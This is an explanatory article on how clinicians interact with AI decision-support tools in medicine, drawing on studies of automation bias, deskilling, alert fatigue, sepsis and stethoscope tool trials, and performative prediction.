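If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the clinician earns a bonus of 10 for catching one, her effort is 0.5. She then catches half of the errors whether the tool is 90% or 99.9% accurate.

This method was designed for data labelling, where a wrong label can be thrown away. A hospital cannot deliberately show a radiologist a false all-clear for a current patient, because she might miss the error. It could mix old scans with known diagnoses into her worklist, much as Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI errors, but if these made up 5% of the list, one in twenty of her readings would be for a patient who does not need it.

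Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to work independently. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion available for each. When participants were offered a fixed bonus for every image they classified correctly without the AI, they sacrificed accuracy to earn it. A larger bonus, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance and improved the results. However, the researchers had chosen a third of the images because people did better on them than the AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about a tool that is almost always right.

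The Wharton summary also recommends tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases, so it is 90% accurate however the errors are distributed. If the errors are spread evenly, each check has a 10% chance of encountering one. If 9 of them fall among 20 cases that the clinician can recognise as difficult, a check on one of those cases has a 45% chance of encountering an error, and the bonus needed to motivate that check falls by more than three-quarters.

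All three proposals rest on a theory of paid effort that fits clinicians imperfectly. Many hospital doctors and nurses earn a salary that does not vary with each diagnosis, and many would check for the patient's sake well beyond the point where it paid them to. The same arithmetic still applies to whatever motivates them. B is large for a conscientious nurse, so she goes on checking for longer as the tool improves, but her other patients still limit the time she can spend on it.

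### When a better tool makes the pair less accurate

A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, so less checking does not necessarily make the clinician and tool less accurate together. Their joint accuracy falls only if d drops far enough to outweigh the tool's improvement. In the following invented example, a hospital replaces an older tool with a better one.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
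| Standalone accuracy (a) | 80% | 90% |
| Correct override rate (d) | 70% | 10% |
| Harmful override rate (w) | 4% | 2% |
| Tool errors left uncorrected, per 100 cases | 6 | 9 |
| Right answers wrongly overridden, per 100 cases | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Joint accuracy | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The newer tool makes half as many errors, but more of them reach the patient. If the clinicians still corrected 26% of its errors, joint accuracy would be the same as before.

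Under the simplest effort theory, halving the tool's errors would lower a clinician's vigilance from 70% to 35%, not to 10%. If the cost of effort is again e²/2 and she values every right decision equally, her best effort is proportional to the tool's error rate, so d halves when the errors do. Joint accuracy then rises to 91.7%. For d to fall to about 10%, she would also have to overestimate the newer tool, believing it to be 97% accurate.

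*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. The combined output of people and AI rises as the AI improves, provided that people judge its ability correctly. If they overestimate it, they reduce their own effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers the combined output. Underestimating the AI slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. The model measures both how many projects a worker completes and how often each succeeds, so time saved on one case counts as a gain if the worker spends it on another. That is reasonable for a radiology department with a backlog, but a patient whose scan was read more quickly may not benefit from the time saved.

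The joint accuracy of clinician and tool can fall when the tool improves, even if the clinician correctly judges how accurate the tool is. Under the same simple theory, a clinician careful enough to catch every error of an 80% accurate tool would catch half the errors of a 90% accurate one, so joint accuracy would drop from 100% to 95%. It would rise to 96% with a 95% accurate tool and to 99% with a 99% accurate tool, though at 99% the clinician would be correcting almost nothing.

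Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, add a case that hospitals could easily miss, in which a tool gives better answers when it works but fails as often as before. Because its average quality rises, users put in less effort, including in the cases where the tool fails. In their model, the loss from reduced effort can exceed the gain from better answers. None of these theoretical papers measures how often real clinicians are in the range where improving the tool makes overall results worse.

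### Physicians given wrong recommendations

Experiments can show whether clinicians notice a tool's errors, and the results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, reports that ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians relied on the tool too little.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade in about 80% of cases. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats such simulated reading experiments as a signal for further research, since the readers' decisions don't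 affect real patients.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) later tested whether physicians would learn from the results of their own decisions. They recruited physicians online and showed each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

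| | Drug works equally in both groups | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| True effectiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

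Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that a useless drug worked. This may be partly because of which patients they treated. In the second experiment, an average physician saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and about 8 "barely sensitive" ones. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but the first had twice as many apparent successes because physicians treated more of its patients. A physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug did nothing, and following the AI left her with few untreated patients in the first group.

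The effort of checking explains little here, since the evidence appeared on the screen after every decision. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain much either, because neither the physicians' attitudes nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how they treated the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the classification may have been a sensible default, given an unknown disease, an unknown drug and no details about how anyone had tested the AI. This reasoning justifies the first few treatments better than the final judgments, which came after 60 outcomes. The experiments never varied the tool's accuracy, so although they show that physicians can fail to detect a bad tool, they don't show that better tools make physicians less alert.

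In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made the AI less accurate as the experiment went on. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

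Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants correctly overrode the AI 58% of the time and accepted its wrong answers 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5% said unprompted that they had noticed the decline, and the figure rose only to 37.5% when they were asked directly.

In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI alone, so they must have overridden at least 9.5% of its right answers. They accepted bad advice later, but because they rejected good advice early on, "blind trust" is not quite the right description.

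Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to resist the failing AI better. In the last block it did worse, with 52.1% right against 64.6% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. The unassisted answers of those who classified first had not got significantly worse over the four blocks, so some participants gave the right answer and then changed it.

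Effort does not explain this, because these participants had already done the work. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. The advertised 96% may have contributed a lot to this. Someone who believes that figure and knows she is less reliable has good reason to side with the tool when they disagree. If she is making a mistake, it is to keep believing the figure after a long run of disagreements.

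In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so its results mix two kinds of failure. Reliability fell in the same order for everyone, and far more abruptly than it would with most faults in a working hospital. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, though hospital staff would also have more than ten cases in which to notice it.

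### Two years with a pulmonary-embolism tool

Laboratory studies cannot show what happens as clinicians get used to a tool over years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious region. Radiologists rejected 30% of these positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with negative findings in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

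The falling rejection rate could equally reflect a loss of vigilance or learning. In a hypothetical set of 100 positive findings, 15 are wrong. In the first year, radiologists reject 13 of the wrong findings and 17 correct ones, so they make 81 right decisions. Their rejection rate could then fall from 30% to 12% for either reason. If they learn to recognise the tool's good findings, they might reject 12 wrong findings and no correct ones, and make 97 right decisions. If they stop looking closely, they might reject 3 wrong findings and 9 correct ones, and make 79 right decisions.

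Separating the two would require knowing what share of the positive findings were wrong and whether radiologists rejected those in particular. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for this type of tool. If one scan in ten showed a clot, only 41% of the positive findings from a tool with those figures would be correct, and it would be alarming if radiologists accepted 88% of them. The tool in this hospital may well be much more specific.

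Third, the tool itself may have improved. Its developers integrated it more closely with the queue and the image viewer during the study, although its core functionality stayed the same. A clearer display could persuade a radiologist to accept a correct finding that she would have missed earlier, which would lower the rejection rate even if she checked just as carefully.

The average radiologist also went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. The extra practice with the tool could help radiologists learn, but they may also have less time for each scan, which could lead them to cut corners. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosing a clot rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see as a sign that radiologists were not rushing. But most of that time may not have been spent reading the scan, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone looked at the images.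 Mortality was roughly unchanged, which rules out a disaster, but a modest number of misread scans would hardly affect it.

Radiologists who paid moderate attention to the AI's alerts agreed with it most often. Those who hovered the mouse over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive findings, compared with 81% for both those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45%. The 8% group may have bypassed the tool while the 45% group scrutinised it, so a hospital that monitored only override rates would see no difference between them.

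Follow-up scans cannot establish whether radiologists had learned what the AI was good at or had developed automation bias, partly because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not choose between the two explanations, and their evidence does not justify choosing. The heart-sound experiment makes loss of vigilance plausible, but its participants had far less opportunity to learn what the tool was good at than a radiologist has in two years.

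### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who has stopped checking can start again right away if she still knows how. If she has lost the skill through lack of practice, d stays low even when she checks, and a warning that the tool is failing comes too late to help her.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

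A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the AI, because anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures per doctor, could have lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding a single signal open to confounding, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a short comment on colonoscopy after a positive stool test, also advises caution. Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill. Doctors who had become used to prompts may have searched less actively without them, which might pass sooner than a loss of skill would.

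The loss should also be compared with the gain from using the tool. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, which the same review describes, AI assistance raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who gained 14 percentage points with the tool and lost 6 without it would still find more adenomas overall if she nearly always had the tool. The loss would matter most in a centre that used AI only on some days, or when the tool broke down.

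A Norwegian follow-up found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
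|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did clearly better with AI and returned to about their starting level without it, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the tool. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The raw Polish figures correspond to a ratio of about 0.73, just below the Norwegian interval.

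The two results are less contradictory than they look. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, and a doctor who gets no help from a tool has less reason to depend on it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, whereas Repici and colleagues found that most of the extra adenomas doctors detected with AI were small. If doctors come to rely on AI for the smallest growths, their skill at finding those would presumably fade first, and Pedersen and colleagues did not measure it. Their trial had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial gives good reason to doubt that routine use quickly damages skill in general, but it cannot rule out a slower or narrower loss.

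Accuracy could speed up such a loss by depriving clinicians of practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) develops a result by Singh and colleagues known as the reliability paradox. Suppose that clinicians gain skill when they handle a case in which the AI fails, and lose a little on every case that they leave to it. The share of cases that they must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

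loss per case left to the AI ÷ (gain per failure handled × failure rate + loss per case left to the AI)

If clinicians gain five times as much skill from handling one failure as they lose by leaving one case to the AI, they must work 67% of cases themselves to maintain their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time. When it fails 1% of the time, they must work 95%, which eliminates most of the labour savings the tool was meant to provide.

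These numbers assume that clinicians learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers clinicians who learn something from carefully checking a right answer, and notes that the paradox remains unless this teaches exactly as much as handling a failure. But the paradox can become very small. If checking a right answer teaches half as much, the required share is 27% with a 10% failure rate and 28% with a 1% failure rate. A department planning how many scans its radiologists should read unaided would therefore need to know how much they learn from confirming a correct result, which could matter far more than whether the tool fails in 10% or 1% of cases.

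## Why clinicians ignore accurate tools

Clinicians who ignore a decision-support tool lose the benefit of its correct answers, and their accuracy returns to what it would have been without the tool. The best-known cause is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many alerts, especially false ones, begin to ignore all of them. Extra work and a sense of lost autonomy can also lead clinicians to ignore a tool, even one that is rarely wrong.

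### How a more sensitive alert can find fewer patients

The hypothetical deterioration alert misses 10 of the hospital's 50 deteriorating patients. The hospital could miss fewer by lowering the alert threshold. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts specificity to 75%. The AUROC stays the same, but the PPV falls to about 16%.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 45 |
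| False alerts | 95 | 237.5 |
| PPV | 30% | 16% |
| Alerts that nurses respond to | 80% | 50% |
| Bedside visits | 108 | 141 |
| Deteriorating patients reached | 32 | 22.5 |

The lower threshold flags five more deteriorating patients, but nurses now get more than five false alerts for every true one. If they respond to half of the alerts instead of 80%, they act on about 22 deteriorating patients instead of 32, while making more bedside visits. They reach more of these patients than before only if they respond to more than 71% of alerts.

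These response rates are assumptions, but lack of time alone could cause a fall this large, even if no one lost patience. At ten minutes per bedside check, answering every alert would take 22.5 hours of nursing time at the original threshold and 47 hours at the lower one. A ward that could spare 24 hours could answer every alert at the original threshold but only about half at the lower one.

The change was a mistake by the hospital's own standard. It adds 28.5 false alerts for each additional deteriorating patient it detects, and the hospital accepts only nine. Net benefit would fall from 0.029 to 0.019 even if the nurses answered every alert.

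The example also assumes that nurses skip alerts at random. If they could recognise the false ones at a glance, they could answer half the alerts and still reach all 45 patients.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017) report in *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?* that doctors in the Netherlands and elsewhere often override alerts. Whether that harms anyone depends on which alerts they override. One rule in the Dutch project calls for a blood test within two weeks when an older patient starts an ACE inhibitor, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. Dismissing the reminder does no harm if the general practitioner (GP) has already booked the test, but it puts the patient at risk if the GP has forgotten.

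Expert reviewers can sort overrides into justified and unjustified ones, but a high percentage of justified overrides does not necessarily show good judgment. At the lower threshold, a nurse who tossed a coin to decide whether to dismiss each deterioration alert would dismiss about 119 false alerts and 22 or 23 true ones. A reviewer who counted every dismissal of a false alert as justified would approve 84% of her overrides. When alerts are dismissed at random, the expected share that looks justified is one minus the PPV. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives PPVs from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments, so random dismissals would look justified 46% to 94% of the time.

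A better test is to compare the correct override rate with the harmful one. If both are 50%, the alert might as well be random. If they are 90% and 10%, clinicians are using the alert well, but at a PPV of 16% they would still override 77% of alerts. A hospital that tried to bring that rate down to 50% could easily make care worse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

Clinicians sometimes ignore a tool because it performs poorly. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays when researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical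 Decision Support*, pooled results from several health systems and found an AUROC of 0.65.

The Michigan test is best known for showing that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients, but the scarcity of useful alerts explains more about clinicians' behaviour. Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, only 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. For most of the others, the alert was either false or redundant.

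In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model (an ensemble of decision trees) and can be tuned to each hospital's patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

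| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV, counting each encounter once | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the encounters it flagged did not involve sepsis. The alert burden is even heavier when counted by score instead of by patient, because the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts.

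Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran the second version for almost six months without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases had a PPV of 11%, so staff would have had to evaluate almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. These results are close to those at the invented hospital's lower threshold, though the condition was somewhat rarer at Mass General Brigham. Whether the alerts would have given clinicians new information depends on which orders are taken as a sign that they already suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, but it did not fall when they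 kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics.

Organisations have been slow to replace the first version of Epic's model. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 still used the first. Medlock and colleagues note that bad experiences with one system can make clinicians less willing to accept alerts from another. Clinicians may therefore carry some of their distrust of the first version over to the second, even though it is better. Neither validation study measured whether clinicians acted on the model's alerts.

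### Extra work and lost autonomy

Medlock and colleagues asked 28 Dutch GPs whether they would switch on computer support for each of 20 rules about prescribing for older patients. When the GPs declined, their most common reason, given in 60% of cases, was that they could easily recognise when the treatment was needed. In 30% of cases they said that support would interrupt their way of working, and in only 7% they said that it was frequently wrong.

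This small 2011 survey covered fixed rules that the GPs had not yet used, so it can't measure how they would have reacted to months of false alerts. It does suggest that many objections would remain even if a model were more accurate. For most rules the GPs preferred a pop-up to an item on a to-do list, so they did not object to interruption in itself. They were also much more likely to want support where they thought their own practice fell short.

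Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, argue that more tools fail because of poor implementation than because of weak models. An accurate prediction can arrive too late, be buried in the health record or identify a risk that nobody can act on. A tool can also shift work from physicians to nurses or pharmacists without anyone acknowledging it, so a physician may reasonably approve of an alert that a nurse reasonably ignores.

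Autonomy is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from interviews. In *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about a tool that recommends changes to asthma treatment. The clinicians liked having help choosing between options but wanted to be able to override the tool. One nurse found it strange to be "told what to do by a tool" because deciding was "kind of our job". Another, with 20 years' experience, went against a recommendation and felt no need to explain why. A third disagreed with a recommendation but wasn't sure how to proceed and wanted somewhere to record her reasons.

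Clinicians also doubted recommendations when they couldn't see how the tool had produced them. The doubt is reasonable when they know something about the patient that the tool may not have considered, because without an explanation they can't tell whether it did. Morton and colleagues suggest that even small wording changes, such as showing that a recommendation agrees with national guidance, may help. The interviews provide little evidence about long-term use, because the seven clinicians who had used the tool with real patients had done so in only four or five consultations each.

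### A stethoscope that most practices stopped using

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to carry on as usual or to receive an AI stethoscope that clinicians could use at their own discretion. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then check for a weakened heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and valve disease.

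After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with existing record systems. False positives may also have contributed. Two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, a PPV of about one-third, similar to that of the invented deterioration alert.

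An intention-to-treat analysis of such a trial compares all patients in the practices that received the device with all patients in those that did not, whether or not anyone used it. An as-used (or per-protocol) analysis compares only the patients whom a GP examined using the device with similar patients in the other practices. The figures below are ratios of diagnosis rates, with 95% confidence intervals, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

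| New diagnoses | Intention to treat | As used |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant increase | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant increase | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The intention-to-treat results for the second and third conditions come from Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. News reports in August 2025 gave only the as-used results, because the researchers had presented those at a conference.

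The as-used comparison does not establish that the stethoscope works and GPs merely failed to use it. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. GPs chose whom to examine, presumably patients whose hearts worried them, while the comparison patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation. The researchers matched the two groups as well as they could, but they could link the records of only about half of the examined patients.

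Low use doesn't fully reconcile the two columns either. GPs carried out 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients had one. If those patients would otherwise have had an average chance of a heart failure diagnosis, multiplying it by 2.33 would have raised the overall rate by 2.4%, slightly more than the 2% increase at the top of the intention-to-treat interval. But GPs were supposed to use the device on patients with symptoms such as breathlessness, whose chance of a diagnosis was probably well above average. If it was five times the average, the overall rate should have risen by about 12%. Random differences between the two groups of practices could have hidden part of a real increase, but the true effect of an examination is probably smaller than 2.33.

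### An emergency department over four weeks

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) documents the decline in more detail. It reports an emergency-department trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. One emergency unit had access to SHAKED for four weeks while a parallel unit worked as usual, with 1,138 patients in total. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

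The odds that a physician would open the software also fell during each shift, by 28% with every additional hour on duty. If that rate held throughout, a physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but departments may also be busier later in a shift, and even a rested physician might skip the software when the waiting room is full.

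The comparison between units corresponds to an intention-to-treat analysis, because it includes patients whose physicians never opened the tool. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but that difference could have been due to chance. Yesil doesn't report outcomes by whether physicians actually used the tool, and they would be hard to interpret, since physicians didn't choose at random when to use it. For example, the odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

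That selectiveness suggests that non-use is not always a failure. A physician who consults the tool for hard cases and skips it for a sprained ankle uses her time well. But the tool's benefit to patients shouldn't depend on how long she has been at work. A patient with a difficult problem in the eighth hour of her shift needs the tool at least as much as one in the first hour.

### When the right to adjust is worth its cost

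In early experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is better than the alternative. A nurse sees such a mistake with every false alert. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could make small corrections to its answers.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested both the benefit and the drawback of letting people adjust an estimate. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it as much as they liked.

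Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their adjustments made the estimates slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks. They changed 64% of the more accurate estimates and 60% of the least accurate ones, and made smaller changes to the least accurate ones, so they were not targeting the model's errors.

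The participants were not experts and had no information that the model lacked, so clinicians who do have such information might adjust its estimates more wisely. The experiment also could not show any benefit from using the model more, because participants who turned it down got an equally good estimate from a person. In a hospital, the alternative to the tool is usually the clinician's unaided judgment, which may be worse.

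Average accuracy over all cases is then

u × A + (1 − u) × H

where u is the share of cases in which clinicians use the tool, A is their accuracy when they use it and H is their accuracy when they don't. Write u₀ and A₀ for a tool whose answers they must accept unchanged, and u₁ and A₁ for one they may adjust. As long as clinicians do better with the adjustable tool than without any tool, adjustment raises overall accuracy if

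u₁ ÷ u₀ > (A₀ − H) ÷ (A₁ − H)

In words, use of the tool has to grow by a larger factor than the one by which adjustment shrinks its advantage.

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, clinicians' adjustments reduce this to 87%, and clinicians alone are right in 75%. Adjustment shrinks the tool's advantage from 15 points to 12, so clinicians must use the tool over a quarter more often for overall accuracy to improve. If use rises from 50% to 80% of cases, overall accuracy improves from 82.5% to 84.6%. A rise from 66% to 73%, as in the experiment, would not be enough. If clinicians alone were right in 85% of cases, use would have to rise to more than two and a half times its original level, which is impossible from a starting point of 50%. Letting clinicians adjust the tool's output is therefore most valuable where the tool is much more accurate than they are and they would otherwise refuse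 to use it.

Giving clinicians more control cannot make up for a tool that takes too much time. The GPs in TRICORDER could use the stethoscope whenever they liked, and the emergency physicians could ignore SHAKED, yet use fell in both trials. More control addresses the objection to being told what to do, but it doesn't remove an extra step from a ten-minute appointment.

The equivalent choice for the deterioration alert is whether a nurse who answers it may decide that the patient doesn't need the rapid-response team. Suppose that nurses answer 80% of alerts if they may decide this, but only 50% if they must call the team every time they answer. At the original threshold, they would reach 32 deteriorating patients under the first rule and 20 under the second. Even if they wrongly decided not to call the team for 11 of the 32, they would still get help to 21 patients, one more than under the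 stricter rule.

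## How acting on a prediction changes its measured accuracy

The tables so far compare the deterioration alert with what would happen to patients if nobody acted on it. In practice, staff treat many of the patients it flags, and a patient who stays stable as a result looks like a false alarm in the records. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, as when doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death. Both are feedback loops, in which a tool's output changes clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes, and those changes then affect the tool or its measured accuracy.

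### Predictions that prevent their own outcome

If clinicians treat 32 (80%) of the 40 patients with true alerts, and treatment prevents deterioration half of the time, 16 patients who would have deteriorated stay stable.

| | If nobody acts | Recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 40 | 24 |
| Alerts not followed by deterioration | 95 | 111 |
| Deteriorations without an alert | 10 | 10 |
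| PPV | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89% |
| Net benefit | 0.029 | 0.012 |

The model is the same in both columns. If the alert affects patients only through this treatment, its PPV falls in a simple way:

observed PPV = true PPV × (1 − share of true alerts treated × share of treatments that work)

Measured accuracy therefore falls further as clinicians trust the alert more. If they treated 40% of true alerts, the observed PPV would be 24%, and if they treated all of them, it would be 15%. If the treatment also always worked, no alert would be followed by a deterioration, so PPV and sensitivity would both be zero. A hospital whose staff ignored the alert would still record a PPV of 30%, so ranking hospitals by the alert's measured accuracy would wrongly place it above one whose staff used the alert to prevent deteriorations.

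In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated the effect on a published model by altering its patient records. They marked some flagged but untreated patients as treated, then erased the bad outcomes of some of those patients. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions stayed the same. A value below 0.5 means the model seems to rank patients backwards. This can happen because treatment prevents events among high-scoring patients, leaving most of the remaining events among low-scoring ones.

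The hospital cannot distinguish this apparent decline from a real one using the recorded figures alone. A worse alert that nobody acted on, in a hospital where 34 patients per 1,000 deteriorated, could produce the same table. If the hospital raised the alert threshold to restore the PPV, it would silence some alerts that were saving patients. Nurses now see 4.6 apparently false alerts for each confirmed one, up from 2.4, and may start to ignore the alerts even though the increase comes from their own successful responses.

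### Performative prediction

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-negating loops from self-fulfilling ones. A readmission model is self-negating if a high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. A mortality model is self-fulfilling if a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

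*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a distribution map, D(θ), describes the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that its own use produces, no other model would have a lower average error. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The stable and optimal models can differ, and neither is necessarily the best for patients, because performative risk measures prediction errors rather than deaths. A mortality model could achieve a very low performative risk if doctors withdrew life support from everyone it expected to die.

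Whether a particular prediction affects its own outcome is an empirical question. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose to answer it before anyone builds the model, by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. Their simplest case requires at least this many patients in each group:

3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2 × difference²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and the difference is the gap between them. If random alerts lowered the deterioration rate from 5% to 3%, each group would need about 740 patients. If they lowered it only to 4.5%, each would need about 13,900. Even then, the expected difference would only just reach statistical significance, so the test would miss it about half the time.

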